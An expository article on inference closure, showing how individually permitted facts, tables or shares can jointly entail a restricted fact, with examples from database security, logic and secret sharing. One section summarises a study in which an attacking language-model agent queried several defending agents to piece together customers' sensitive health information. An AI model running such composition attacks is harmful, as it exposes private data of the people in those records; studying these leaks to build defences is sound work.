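# Inference closure of forbidden knowledge: why permitted facts can entail restricted ones

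## Regions of knowledge and what it means to close one

A rule that keeps someone from learning certain things normally lists those things and leaves everything else open. The list has inference closure when nobody can infer anything on it from what the rule leaves open. Lists drawn up by hand often lack this property, because facts that are harmless individually can together reveal a forbidden one. The problem first arose in database security and has since appeared in privacy regulation and in attempts to keep AI systems ignorant of dangerous subjects.

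### A server log in two tables

A small example in *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance* (Aucher, Boella and van der Torre, 2011) illustrates most of the difficulty. A web server keeps a log of which user contacted which websites. The users would not want that log published, but parts of it are useful to other people, such as those who configure firewalls or compile statistics on web traffic. So the operator replaces each user's name with a number, which a hash function (a fixed procedure for turning text into a code) computes from the name. Table *c* links users to numbers, and table *e* links numbers to the websites visited. Outsiders may know either table, but not *v*, the list of who visited what. However, anyone who holds both tables can look up a name in *c*, find the same number in *e* and read off the sites. In symbols, c ∧ e → v.

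The forbidden part of this example is a *region*, a declared set of facts or questions that a given *knower* is not to learn. The knower here is whoever receives the tables, but a knower can also be a group of people or an AI system. *v* is a *restricted fact* because it lies inside the region, while *c* and *e* are *permitted facts* because they lie outside it. The knower's *background knowledge* is everything the knower knows before learning any permitted fact, including general laws. In this example, it includes the fact that a number stands for the same user in both tables.

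A set of facts *entails* another fact when that fact is true in every situation where all the facts in the set are true. Given the background knowledge, *c* and *e* together entail *v*, but neither does alone. The *deductive closure* of a set is the set together with everything it entails, so the closure of the two tables contains *v* and whatever follows from *v*, such as whether two named users read the same newspaper. A *premise set* is a group of permitted facts that, with the background knowledge, entails a restricted fact but would not if any member were removed. The pair {c, e} is therefore a premise set for *v*.

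A restricted fact can have more than one premise set. If the hash function *h* becomes available, a recipient who also has a list of the users' names can compute *c*, so {h, e} is a premise set for *v* as well. Restricting *c* therefore does not protect *v* while *h* is available.

### Which set has to be closed

The word "closed" can mislead here, because a forbidden region should not be closed in the logical sense. In logic, a set is closed under inference when it contains everything it entails, so a closed region that forbids *v* would also forbid every consequence of *v*. One such consequence is that somebody visited some website, which is no secret and which anyone can see from *e*.

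The permitted facts have to include everything that can be inferred from them. Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, described the problem as preventing people from inferring unauthorized information by combining authorized information. Their formal version appears in a survey for the US National Computer Security Center by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*. There is an inference problem if the set of all responses that a user with a given clearance may see is not "inferentially closed", that is, if the user can infer from those responses something outside the set.

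In another example from Aucher and colleagues, a person's address consists of a street, a house number and a town. Anyone who knows the address knows the street, so a rule that forbids knowledge of the street must also forbid knowledge of the address. A rule that forbids only knowledge of the address can still permit knowledge of the street. In general, forbidding knowledge of a fact means forbidding knowledge of anything that entails it, and permitting knowledge of a fact means permitting knowledge of whatever follows from it.

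A fact that entails the restricted one by itself must be withheld. When two facts entail it only together, the prohibition applies to the combination, and logic does not determine which of the two to withhold. Accordingly, in the logic that Aucher and colleagues develop, permission to send *c* and permission to send *e* do not imply permission to send both.

The definition can now be exact. A region is *inference-closed* when all the permitted facts, taken together with the background knowledge, entail nothing inside it. Write F for the set of facts under discussion, R for the region, B for the background knowledge, and Cn(X) for everything that the knower's rules of inference yield from a set X. The condition is

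Cn((F \ R) ∪ B) ∩ R = ∅

A region is closed when nothing inside it can be inferred from all the facts outside it combined with the background knowledge.

For the server log, F is {c, e, v}, and the region {v} fails the test. The region {v, e} passes, because the table of users and numbers gives no information about websites. Aucher and colleagues imagine an operator who makes this change after a hacker's attack, adding *e* to what the recipient may not know. The region {v, c} also passes, but it fails once the hash function is among the permitted facts, whereas {v, e} still passes. The condition is strict because it counts every permitted fact at once, whether or not any real recipient will ever collect them all.

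It also has two parameters, the background knowledge B and the rules of inference behind Cn, and changing either may open a region that was closed. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left the rules unspecified. They required only that every fact yield itself and that conclusions drawn from other conclusions count, and they mentioned first-order logic and statistical inference among the possible choices. Ashby and colleagues list several kinds of background knowledge that a database user may have: the names of tables and columns, the absence of an expected entry, specialist knowledge, and common sense. Many researchers made the problem manageable with a "closed-world assumption", under which only information represented in the database counts, but Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries will use other information too.

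Rowe (1989), in *Inference-security analysis using resolution theorem-proving*, illustrates both parameters. A navy crew learns from its sensors that a distant ship has abruptly changed course. The crew knows that ships are expensive to run and do not turn without a reason. The ship is on the open ocean, so it is not avoiding land or a reef, and there is no storm ahead. A civilian ship would have almost no other reason to turn, so the ship must be military. Further clues, such as a burst of radio traffic before the turn, may point to its orders.

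This is reasoning by elimination. Rowe complained that most rule-based expert systems of the time could not do it. They reached only positive conclusions about single facts. Given "if A then B" and the fact that B is false, they could not conclude that A is false. An analyst who tests a region with such a system may find it closed only because the system cannot draw conclusions that the adversary can. Rowe instead used resolution, a proof procedure that eventually derives every conclusion that follows from its premises, though its running time can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

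### Rules about actions and rules about knowledge

The server's operator can write two kinds of rule: rules about the server's actions, such as "do not send this table", and rules about the recipient's knowledge, such as "the recipient must not come to know *v*".

Rules about actions are easy to apply, since a filter can compare each outgoing message with a list, but they are hard to write. To protect *v*, the operator needs one rule that bars *c* after *e* has gone out and another that bars *e* after *c* has gone out. The hash function needs similar rules, and none of these rules will cover a way of computing *v* that somebody devises later. Banning requests for names is not enough either. Aucher and colleagues give the example of a query for everyone born in Amsterdam on a certain day who drives a blue Mercedes and married someone from Paris on another given date, which may well identify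 a single person.

A rule about what a recipient may know can be short and still cover routes to restricted knowledge that nobody has thought of. It is hard to apply because every message changes what the recipient knows. The security monitor, the program that guards the data, has to work out each change, including anything the recipient can infer by combining the new message with earlier ones. For example, table *c* may be acceptable to release before *e* has been sent, but forbidden afterwards.

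*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) explains why ordinary access control cannot handle this problem. An operating system can break a complex operation into single accesses and allow or deny each one independently, but a database that protects secret information must also take into account the answers it has already given the user.

Aucher and colleagues keep the monitor's task manageable by assuming that the server sends only true messages and is the recipient's only source of information about the log. The monitor then needs only a record of its own messages and the general laws that connect them. These are strong assumptions. A recipient who already obtained *c* from someone else will learn *v* from a message that the monitor classifies as safe.

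Closure matters because it connects the two kinds of rule. If a region is inference-closed, the simple filter is enough. It blocks everything inside the region and sends anything else in any order, without keeping a history. Refusals need separate care because a refusal can itself reveal a secret. If the region is not closed, as with {v}, someone must track every disclosure, or the recipient can infer the restricted fact from permitted ones. Using the closed region {v, e} spares the operator this tracking, but it also denies the statistician a table that was harmless alone.

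### From census tables to language models

In *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, Thuraisingham traces what database researchers call the "inference problem" to work on statistical databases in the early 1970s. Interested organizations, including census bureaus, wanted to release totals and averages without exposing any individual.

Dobkin and colleagues give an example in which permitted totals reveal every individual contribution. Nine donors, C1 to C9, have given money to political parties. A user may ask only for the total given by all donors who share an attribute, such as their industry, political leaning or part of the country. Each of the twelve such totals covers three donors. The sugar industry (C4, C5 and C6) gave $120,000 and the Northeast (C1, C4 and C5) gave $90,000, so C6 gave $30,000 more than C1. Further subtractions give every other contribution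 in terms of C1's. The steel industry's total of $270,000 then shows that C1 gave $60,000, which determines the other eight amounts. The sugar and Northeast totals alone don't determine C6's contribution, but a user who already knew C1's could calculate it from those two totals.

From the mid-1970s through the 1980s, the US Department of Defense supported research on multilevel databases, in which items carry different classifications and users hold different clearances. Su and Ozsoyoglu write that research on multilevel relational systems, which store data in linked tables, began with a summer study at Woods Hole in 1982. The standard worries had the same form as the server log. In Thuraisingham's example, names and salaries are each unclassified, but the link between a name and a salary is classified. A user can find that link by retrieving names with employee numbers, later retrieving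 salaries with employee numbers, and matching the records by number.

Ashby and colleagues point out that, unlike in other security failures, nobody breaks through any protection. The leak comes from the meaning of data that the user was entitled to see. Their survey also reports that a general solution is impossible, because no database designer can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. These are the two parameters of the definition, and a designer does not control them.

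The problem returns in AI systems when some agents hold the tables and another agent asks for them. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several language-model agents a table that was harmless alone, such as customer numbers with names, or customer numbers with medical products bought. An attacking agent questioned them in turn to infer something sensitive, for example that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. When the defending agents relied on ordinary step-by-step reasoning about each request, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of which questions to ask, although the defenders could refuse to answer. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of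 privacy in such agents, calls this effect composition (the combined effect of several disclosures that each looked acceptable) and describes it as the kind of leak that step-by-step controls address least.

In the other form, the knower is the AI system itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed documents on the subject from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the rest. The stricter version of their filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the filtered subject, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and resisted learning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. They could still use the information when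 given it, for instance through a search tool.

A filter of this kind judges each document separately, but it is meant to limit what a model knows after reading all the documents that pass. The model also has enormous background knowledge, since it learns from everything else in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recalls the surprising finding that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that their training data did not seem to contain. This is weak evidence of inference, because the knowledge may have been in passages that nobody thought to check. But it does show how hard it is to tell what a model knows from a list of what it has read.

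## How permitted facts fix a restricted one

Ashby and colleagues describe a classification by the research institute SRI that groups "inference channels" by how certain the inference is. In a deductive channel, a user can formally prove the restricted data from the permitted data. In an abductive channel, the user could complete the proof only by making a further assumption. In a probabilistic channel, the permitted data make the restricted fact more likely than the owner is willing to accept.

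Deductive channels take a few recurring forms, all of which work by removing alternatives. An *alternative world* is a possible situation that is consistent with the permitted facts but in which the restricted fact is false. The knower cannot be certain of the restricted fact until no such world remains, at which point the permitted facts fix it.

### Linking tables

The recipient of the server log linked two tables through the number they shared. *Detecting Information Leakage in Database Access Control With Help from Data Exchange* (Chirkova and Yu, 2013) gives a version with salaries. A company has a table of names, departments and salaries, and wants to keep secret who earns what. It lets some users see two extracts, one listing each employee's department and the other listing the salaries each department pays. Suppose the first extract contains only "John Doe, Sales" and the second only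 "Sales, $50,000". Only one table could have produced both extracts, so John Doe must earn $50,000.

The link works here because there is only one salary in Sales. If the second extract had listed two salaries for Sales, the same reasoning would only have narrowed John Doe's salary to those two. Whether two extracts are safe together can therefore depend on the data in them as well as on their design.

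Chains can be longer, as in an example from *Inference and Cover Stories*, a US government paper. Three unclassified tables link flights to pilots, pilots to organizations, and organizations to types of mission, so anyone who follows the links can find the purpose of a flight. A cover story (a false entry for users without clearance) does not protect the relationship between a flight and its purpose if it appears in only one place, because the true information is available elsewhere. The paper suggests putting a second cover story in one of the three linking tables, or redesigning or reclassifying the tables.

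### Eliminating candidates

Suppose that exactly one of four employees, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, wrote an anonymous complaint and sent it from an office computer one day, and that the company withholds the author's name. The permitted attendance records show that Ana, Ben and Carla were all away that day. Any two of these absences would leave two possible authors, but all three together leave only Dev.

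The conclusion also depends on the background knowledge that the author is one of these four. Someone who thinks a fifth person might have written the complaint can't identify Dev from the same records. Rowe's navy crew similarly relied on a list of the ordinary reasons for a ship to turn.

A refusal to answer can eliminate the last alternative to a restricted fact. In an example from Aucher and colleagues, someone asks whether a certain person is a secret agent. If the person were not an agent, the reply would be "no", so the reply "I cannot tell this to you" shows that the person is one. Aucher and colleagues conclude that the recipient must not learn of the prohibition either. A recipient who does not know when the system refuses to answer cannot make this inference.

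### Subtracting totals

A personnel office may refuse to disclose anyone's salary but publish totals for groups. Suppose the ten members of a department earn a total of $612,000, and the nine members other than the manager earn $540,000. The difference, $72,000, is the manager's salary. A rule that permits only totals for nine or more people would allow both totals to be published.

Linear algebra gives the general condition. Each total is an equation in the unknown salaries, with a coefficient of 1 for everyone in the group and 0 for everyone else. Without other information about the amounts, the knower can determine a person's salary if and only if adding and subtracting multiples of these equations can leave only that salary. Dobkin and colleagues' example with nine donors requires several such steps, while the manager's salary requires one.

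Even one total can be enough if the reader knows something else about the amounts. If bonuses cannot be negative and a department's bonuses add up to zero, then nobody there received one. A later total can also provide the second equation. If the office publishes the department's total every month and one person leaves, the drop equals that person's salary, as long as no other salary changed. If other salaries may have changed, the drop is only evidence about that person's salary, and working out how much it reveals requires probability.

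### Dependencies between attributes

In many databases, the values in one column determine the values in another. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a company that pays all employees of the same rank the same salary. A *functional dependency* X → Y holds when any two records with the same X also have the same Y, so here RANK → SALARY. If ranks are classified secret and salaries top secret, a user with only secret clearance can work out salaries from ranks.

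Besides knowing that rank fixes salary, the user needs to know which salary goes with which rank. Su and Ozsoyoglu point out that every employee already knows one entry of the pay scale, their own rank and salary, and can apply it to everyone else of that rank. In their university example, a formula fixes a student's grade-point average from the student's grades, so anyone who knows the formula and the grades can compute the average.

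Dependencies also combine. If a name fixes a rank and a rank fixes a salary, then a name fixes a salary. Su and Ozsoyoglu note that the full set of dependencies that follow from a given list can be exponentially larger than the list itself. Fortunately, nobody has to write out the full set to learn what a particular user can reach. A standard procedure computes the *attribute closure*, the set of all attributes that a given starting set fixes:

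1. Start with the attributes that the knower already has.
2. Go through the dependencies one by one. Whenever the set contains everything on the left of an arrow, add whatever is on the right.
3. If this pass added anything, repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the two dependencies are RANK → SALARY and NAME → RANK, checked in that order, and someone starts with a name. The first pass adds only the rank, because the rank is not yet in the set when RANK → SALARY is checked. The second pass adds the salary, and the third adds nothing, so the procedure stops with {NAME, RANK, SALARY}. Starting from a rank gives {RANK, SALARY}, and starting from a salary gives only {SALARY}, since several ranks might have the same salary.

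The procedure always ends, because every pass except the last adds at least one attribute. Its result lists the attributes that the knower can derive if they have the tables behind the arrows. For an employee's salary, the premise set is that employee's entry in the staff list and the matching entry in the pay scale, and restricting only the salary column leaves both entries unprotected.

The procedure can also use only the dependencies on its list. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a project at the University of California, Davis, looked for dependencies that hold in the data although no general rule requires them. If a company's vice-presidents earn different amounts, job title does not fix salary throughout the company, so a designer would not list that dependency. Job title may still fix salary in the lower ranks, however. The researchers therefore examined both the queries users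 sent and the tables they received.

A looser kind of dependency fixes a set of values instead of a single one. In a military example from Su and Ozsoyoglu, a mission involves three warships and three types of weapon. Each record names one weapon that one ship carries, and three of the records are classified above the user's clearance. A user who knows that every ship on the mission carries the same weapons can infer those three records from the visible ones.

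### Definitions

Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, describes a database with a table of fathers and their children, a table of grandfathers and their grandchildren, and a rule that the father of a father is a grandfather. If the first table shows that Xavier is Zeno's father and Zeno is Yann's father, a user can apply the rule to infer that Xavier is Yann's grandfather without seeing the second table. Restricting the table of grandfathers therefore achieves little while the table of fathers is open.

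A reader can also apply a definition in reverse, inferring from a label that its defining condition holds. Thuraisingham mentions defining a senior employee as one who earns more than $40,000. With that definition, a permitted list of senior employees shows that each of them earns more than $40,000. If the list is complete, it also shows that no other employee does.

The law about grandfathers yields only positive conclusions if it is read as a one-way rule. It shows that Xavier is a grandfather, but it cannot show that another man is not, since he might have a grandchild through a daughter. A full "if and only if" definition settles whether or not each man is a grandfather once the table of fathers is complete. It therefore fixes the entire table of grandfathers, which raises the general question of when the answers to some queries fix the whole answer to another.

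### When permitted queries determine another query

Nash, Segoufin and Vianu, in *Views and Queries*, give an exact definition. They call the permitted queries *views* and write V for the whole set of them, Q for another query and D for a database. V *determines* Q if, for all databases D₁ and D₂,

V(D₁) = V(D₂) implies Q(D₁) = Q(D₂).

The permitted queries V determine a restricted query Q if any two databases that give the same answers to every query in V also give the same answer to Q. To show that V does not determine Q, it is enough to find two databases that give the same answers to V but different answers to Q.

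*Interpolation and Query Rewriting* (Benedikt, 2026) illustrates this with a university. One permitted view lists professors' surnames with their departments, and another lists students with their advisors' surnames. The second view directly answers the query for a student's advisor, but the two views do not determine which students have an advisor in the history department. Suppose a student's advisor is called Smith, and one professor Smith teaches history while another teaches mathematics. The advisor could be the historian in one possible database and the mathematician in another, with the same views in both.

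The views can still leak a restricted fact. At a university where the only Smith is in the history department, the same two views show that the student's advisor is a historian. Determinacy requires the views to fix the answer in every possible database, but a leak occurs if they fix it in the real one. Chirkova and Yu draw this distinction in their work on salaries, which asks what parts of a secret answer follow from the particular answers users have received. John Doe's salary followed from two extracts that do not determine salaries in general.

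Determinacy can also hold where an experienced reviewer would see no connection. Imagine a network of computers joined by one-way links. The operator publishes a complete list of the pairs joined by a route of exactly three links, and another list for exactly four. The operator withholds the list for exactly five. Joining the published lists end to end gives routes of six, seven, eight or more links, but never five. Yet the two lists determine the third, a result that Francis, Segoufin and Sirangelo (2015), in *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries Using Views*, call "not immediate to see". Writing P₃, P₄ and P₅ for the three lists, the formula is

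P₅(x, y) ⇔ ∃z [ P₄(x, z) ∧ ∀v ( P₃(v, z) → P₄(v, y) ) ].

There is a five-link route from x to y exactly when x can reach some z in four links, and every node that can reach z in three links can also reach y in four.

Suppose a five-link route runs from x to y, and let z be the last stop before y. Then x reaches z in four links, and anything that reaches z in three links can reach y in four by taking the final link from z to y. Conversely, suppose some z has both properties. On a four-link route from x to z, the first stop after x reaches z in three links, so by the second property it reaches y in four. Adding the link from x to that stop gives a five-link route from x to y.

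The condition "everything that reaches z" requires complete lists, so a few leaked entries would not be enough. The same two lists do not determine which pairs are joined by exactly two links. Francis and colleagues point out that a network consisting of a single two-link route and a network with no links both produce two empty lists.

Researchers who specialize in these questions had overlooked such cases. The queries here are conjunctive, which means that each one is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as a first link, a second and a third. According to Nash and colleagues, the conventional wisdom was that if conjunctive views determine a conjunctive query, another conjunctive query over the views must give the answer. One of the conference papers that *Views and Queries* extends contained a theorem to that effect, for databases of any size, which Nash and colleagues now call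 erroneous. The formula for five links needs "for every", which conjunctive queries do not have. *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (2015) showed that determinacy is undecidable even for conjunctive queries, so no algorithm can replace the reviewer in every case.

### Beth's theorem

Knowing that permitted facts determine an answer might seem less dangerous than knowing how to work it out. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth shows that, in first-order logic, the two go together. (First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".)

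*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) explains **Beth's definability theorem** with the words "taller than" and "tallest". Suppose a theory states how the two are related and that no two people are the same height. The theory *implicitly defines* "tallest" in terms of "taller than" if any two situations with the same people that match on who is taller than whom also match on who is tallest. An *explicit definition* is a formula that can replace the word, such as "nobody is taller than this person". The theorem states that if a first-order theory defines a term implicitly, it also contains an explicit definition of it. In Beth's original version, the definition may use all the theory's other vocabulary. A stronger "projective" version applies to definitions that use only a chosen part of the vocabulary, such as the permitted part.

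The converse is easy, since a formula in permitted terms cannot give different results where the permitted facts are the same. Padoa's method, an older technique, uses this to show that a term has no definition. Suppose Ana is taller than Ben and Carla. Ben is taller than Carla in one situation and shorter in another. Ana is the tallest in both, so "tallest" does not define "taller than". *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) reports that Beth reached his theorem by reflecting on this method. The theorem guarantees that such a pair of situations exists whenever a term has no definition.

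This means that when permitted terms fix a restricted one, they also provide a formula for it, so a designer cannot rely on the formula being missing. Benedikt describes algorithms that construct the formula. Given a suitable proof that the permitted views determine a query, they produce a version of the query that uses only those views, in time polynomial in the length of the proof. Someone with such a proof that a forbidden region leaks can therefore use it to work out how to derive the restricted information.

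The theorem guarantees a first-order formula when databases of any size are considered, including infinite ones. Nash and colleagues show that this guarantee fails if only finite databases count, as they do in practice. The answer can still be computed, but expressing it may require a more powerful language than first-order logic. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) proves that the theorem also holds for simple true-or-false statements, so whenever permitted statements fix a restricted one, some combination of them with "and", "or" and "not" expresses it.

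### Two coin tosses

A set of facts can fix a secret even when no single fact in it carries any information about the secret. In most of the examples so far, one of the permitted facts did carry some, and an attentive reviewer might have noticed it. A department's total salary, for instance, limits what any one member can earn.

Two fair coins, tossed independently, give results A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1. The secret S is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match.

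| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who learns only that A is 0 is left with the first two rows. S is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other, so the chance that S is 1 is still one half. The chance is also one half for someone who learns only that A is 1, or who learns only the value of B. Someone who learns both A and B knows S for certain.

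Ashby and colleagues report a measure by Denning and Morgenstern that expresses this in numbers. It is the share of the uncertainty about y that disappears when someone learns x:

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about y before x is known, and Hₓ(y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The uncertainty about S is one bit. Learning only A or only B removes none of it, so the measure is 0 for each. For A and B together, the measure is 1, the highest possible value.

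The example is also symmetrical, because any two of A, B and S determine the third, and any one alone carries no information about either of the others. Nothing about A makes it a more natural fact to withhold than B.

### Secret sharing

Cryptographers build this property on purpose. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead uses arithmetic to divide a secret number into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them reveal it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

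The method works because *k* points fix a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, just as two points fix a straight line. The person dividing the secret chooses a random polynomial *q* whose value at 0 is the secret, and hands out the values *q*(1), *q*(2) and so on as pieces. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of pieces, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by that prime.

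Let the secret be 7, the prime 11 and *k* equal to 3. Suppose the random choice is *q*(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x². The first three pieces are then 2, 1 and 4. For any polynomial of this degree,

*q*(0) = 3*q*(1) − 3*q*(2) + *q*(3),

so the holders of the three pieces compute 6 − 3 + 4 = 7. Someone with only the first two pieces knows that the secret is 3 plus the third piece, modulo 11. Since that piece could be any number from 0 to 10, so could the secret. Shamir shows that the same holds in general: for every possible secret, exactly one polynomial fits the *k* − 1 known pieces, and all these polynomials are equally likely.

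In this example, a reviewer who checks every piece and every pair of pieces would correctly find nothing, although any three pieces reveal the secret. If *k* were 10, the reviewer could check every group of nine and still find nothing.

### Why reviewing facts one at a time fails

Suppose a reviewer examines each proposed disclosure separately and never makes a mistake. The reviewer approves A because it reveals nothing about S on its own, and approves B for the same reason. The recipient gets both facts and can infer S from them. Better training or more expertise would not have prevented this, because both verdicts were correct and the reviewer needed to judge the two facts together.

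The way organizations divide work often produces this failure. Chirkova and Yu describe an employee who works on several projects, each of which independently grants access to part of the same data. Each access rule looks safe to the people who wrote it, but the employee can combine all the data the rules permit. Thuraisingham's security policy therefore lets someone read an item only if they have clearance for it and cannot infer anything unauthorized by combining it with what they have already read and what they know from elsewhere.

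Reviewing combinations of facts quickly becomes impractical. Fifty permitted facts form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 347 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, and would still miss any secret that takes four facts to reveal. There are 230,300 groups of four, and more than a thousand trillion groups of all sizes.

A single test of all fifty permitted facts is enough to show whether any group of them entails a restricted fact, provided that the tester can carry out the reasoning and knows what the recipient knows. If a group entails a restricted fact, the full set does too, because adding facts never removes an entailment. The test does not by itself identify the facts responsible for a leak.

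## Which regions can be closed, and what closing them costs

When a test shows that a region leaks, its designer has to decide what else to withhold. This question has an exact answer for a knower who draws every conclusion that follows from the permitted facts and background knowledge, and who has no other source of information. A region closed against such a knower is also closed against anyone who has the same information but reasons less well.

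The server log is easier to analyze using one entry from each table. Let *c* be the statement "Nora's number is 17", let *e* be "the log shows number 17 visiting a hospital's website", and let *v*, the restricted fact, be "Nora has visited that website". All three are true. The background law is that *c* and *e* together entail *v*. Nora might also have visited the site from a computer the log does not cover, so *v* could be true even if *c* or *e* were false.

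So far, F has contained only *c*, *e* and *v*. A perfect reasoner can also use compound truths, such as "if *c* then *e*", so F must now contain every true statement that can be built from those three. The region {v, e} was closed when *c* was the only other fact. It is no longer closed if the recipient may also learn "if *c* then *e*", because that statement and *c* entail *e*, and *v* follows.

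### Facts that entail the restricted one

A region that contains a fact *s* must also contain every truth that entails *s* given the background knowledge, as in the example of the street and the address. The designer can check each fact separately to see whether it entails *s*.

Two short proofs show that this easy step is not enough.

For any restricted truth *s* and any other truth *p*, the statement "if *p* then *s*" is also true, because this kind of conditional is false only when *p* is true and *s* is false. Anyone who knows both *p* and the conditional can infer *s*, so a closed region containing *s* must also contain *p*, the conditional, or both.

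The proof holds even if *p* has no connection with *s*. Suppose it rained in Lisbon on Tuesday. To protect the fact that Nora visited the hospital's website, the designer must withhold either the fact that it rained or the statement "if it rained in Lisbon on Tuesday, then Nora visited the site". Either is logically sufficient, but any sensible designer would withhold the conditional.

The other proof splits *s* itself. For any statement *q*, true or false,

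s ⇔ (s ∨ q) ∧ (s ∨ ¬q)

Because *s* is true, "*s* or *q*" and "*s* or not *q*" are both true. Together they entail *s*, so a closed region must contain at least one of them. The easy step usually finds neither. "*s* or *q*" does not entail *s* if *q* could be true while *s* is false, and "*s* or not *q*" does not entail *s* if *s* and *q* could both be false.

The splitting proof is a special case of the proof about conditionals. If *p* is the statement "*s* or *q*", then "if *p* then *s*" is equivalent to "*s* or not *q*". The splitting proof shows that a designer can't escape the problem by choosing a restricted fact with no obvious premises, because any statement *q* that is independent of *s* supplies a pair of premises.

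The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) applies the same reasoning to a short list, written here with *s* as the restricted fact: "*s*", "*s* and *q*", "*s* or *q*", and "*s* if and only if *q*". Withholding *s* means also withholding "*s* and *q*", because it entails *s*. Neither of the other two statements entails *s* alone, but together they entail both *s* and *q*. The designer can therefore permit only one of the four statements, either "*s* or *q*" or "*s* if and only if *q*".

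### When a closed region exists

Some closed region contains *s* exactly when the background knowledge does not already entail *s*.

If the background knowledge entails *s*, the knower can infer *s* without learning anything else, so withholding further facts cannot prevent the inference. For example, if a recipient already has both of the server's tables, no rule about future messages will protect *v*.

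If the background knowledge does not entail *s*, the designer can restrict every truth that the background knowledge does not entail. The knower may then learn only what the background knowledge already entails, and none of the restricted truths follow from that.

The same argument applies to several restricted facts. A closed region can contain all of them if the background knowledge entails none of them individually, even if it entails that at least one is true. For example, if a company's staff all know that Ana or Dev wrote a complaint, the company can still keep them from learning that Dev wrote it.

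The region used in this proof permits nothing new, so it is useless in practice. But the proof shows that a designer can always find a closed region around a restricted fact if the knower can't already infer that fact. The remaining question is how much a closed region can permit.

### Choosing which worlds stay open

In every closed region, the permitted facts are the truths that hold in the actual world and in every member of some chosen set of other possible worlds. A possible world is a complete situation consistent with the background knowledge.

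To see why, take any closed region and let K be the set of possible worlds in which all the facts it leaves permitted are true. K includes the actual world, since the permitted facts are true there. The permitted facts entail any truth that holds in every world in K. A closed region cannot contain such a truth, so it must be permitted. The permitted facts are therefore exactly the truths that hold in every world in K.

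Conversely, any set K of worlds that includes the actual world yields a closed region if a designer permits the truths that hold throughout K and restricts all others. Whatever the permitted truths entail also holds throughout K, so it is permitted too.

The region protects *s* if and only if K includes at least one alternative world, meaning a world in which *s* is false. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) has a corresponding condition: a fact can be one agent's secret only if every other agent still considers it possible that the fact is false.

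Closing a region therefore means choosing which worlds to leave open. If the designer leaves more worlds open, fewer truths hold in all of them, so the knower is permitted to learn less. To protect one fact while permitting as much as possible, the designer should leave only one alternative world open.

### The server log in seven worlds

The statements *c*, *e* and *v* can be true or false in eight combinations. The background law excludes the one in which *c* and *e* are true and *v* is false, which leaves seven possible worlds. We can name each world after the statements that are true in it: "all true" (the actual world), "*c* and *v*", "*e* and *v*", "*v* only", "*c* only", "*e* only" and "all false".

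A perfect reasoner treats two statements as the same proposition if they are true in the same worlds. A proposition is then a set of worlds, so seven worlds give 2⁷ = 128 propositions. Half of these include the actual world, so 64 are true. Only eight of the true propositions entail *v*, so the easy step restricts those eight and permits the other 56, which is far too many.

The restricted fact *v* is false in three worlds: "*c* only", "*e* only" and "all false". Opening just one of them makes the set of permitted truths as large as possible. Half of the 64 true propositions also hold in that world, so each of the three sets has 32 members. The table shows these three sets and some smaller ones.

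| Worlds left open besides the actual one | Truths permitted | What the recipient may learn |
|---|---|---|
| *c* only | 32 | *c*, and that *e* and *v* are both true or both false |
| *e* only | 32 | *e*, and that *c* and *v* are both true or both false |
| all false | 32 | that *c*, *e* and *v* are all true or all false |
| *c* only; *e* only | 16 | that *c* or *e* is true, and that *v* is true exactly when both are |
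| *c* only; *c* and *v* | 16 | *c* |
| *c* only; *e* only; all false | 8 | that *v* is true exactly when *c* and *e* both are |
| all six | 1 | nothing new |

With "*c* only" open, the recipient may learn Nora's number but not whether the log shows number 17 visiting the hospital's site. With "*e* only" open, the recipient may learn what the log shows but not Nora's number. The server's operator would expect these two choices. With "all false" open, the recipient may learn "*c* if and only if *e*" but neither *c* nor *e*.

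No closed region that protects *v* can combine the advantages of these choices, because a recipient who learned both *c* and "*c* if and only if *e*" could infer *e* and then *v*. The designer must pick one, and the definition of closure gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The full range of choices is much wider. There are 64 ways to choose a set of worlds from the six other than the actual one. Eight of these sets include no world in which *v* is false, and the other 56 each give a different closed region containing *v*.

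### Half the propositions, one fact in twenty

As in the server log example, whenever the number of possible worlds is finite, half of all true propositions are false in whichever alternative world the designer opens, so they can't be permitted. Each further open world halves the permitted truths again. This seems like an enormous loss for protecting one fact.

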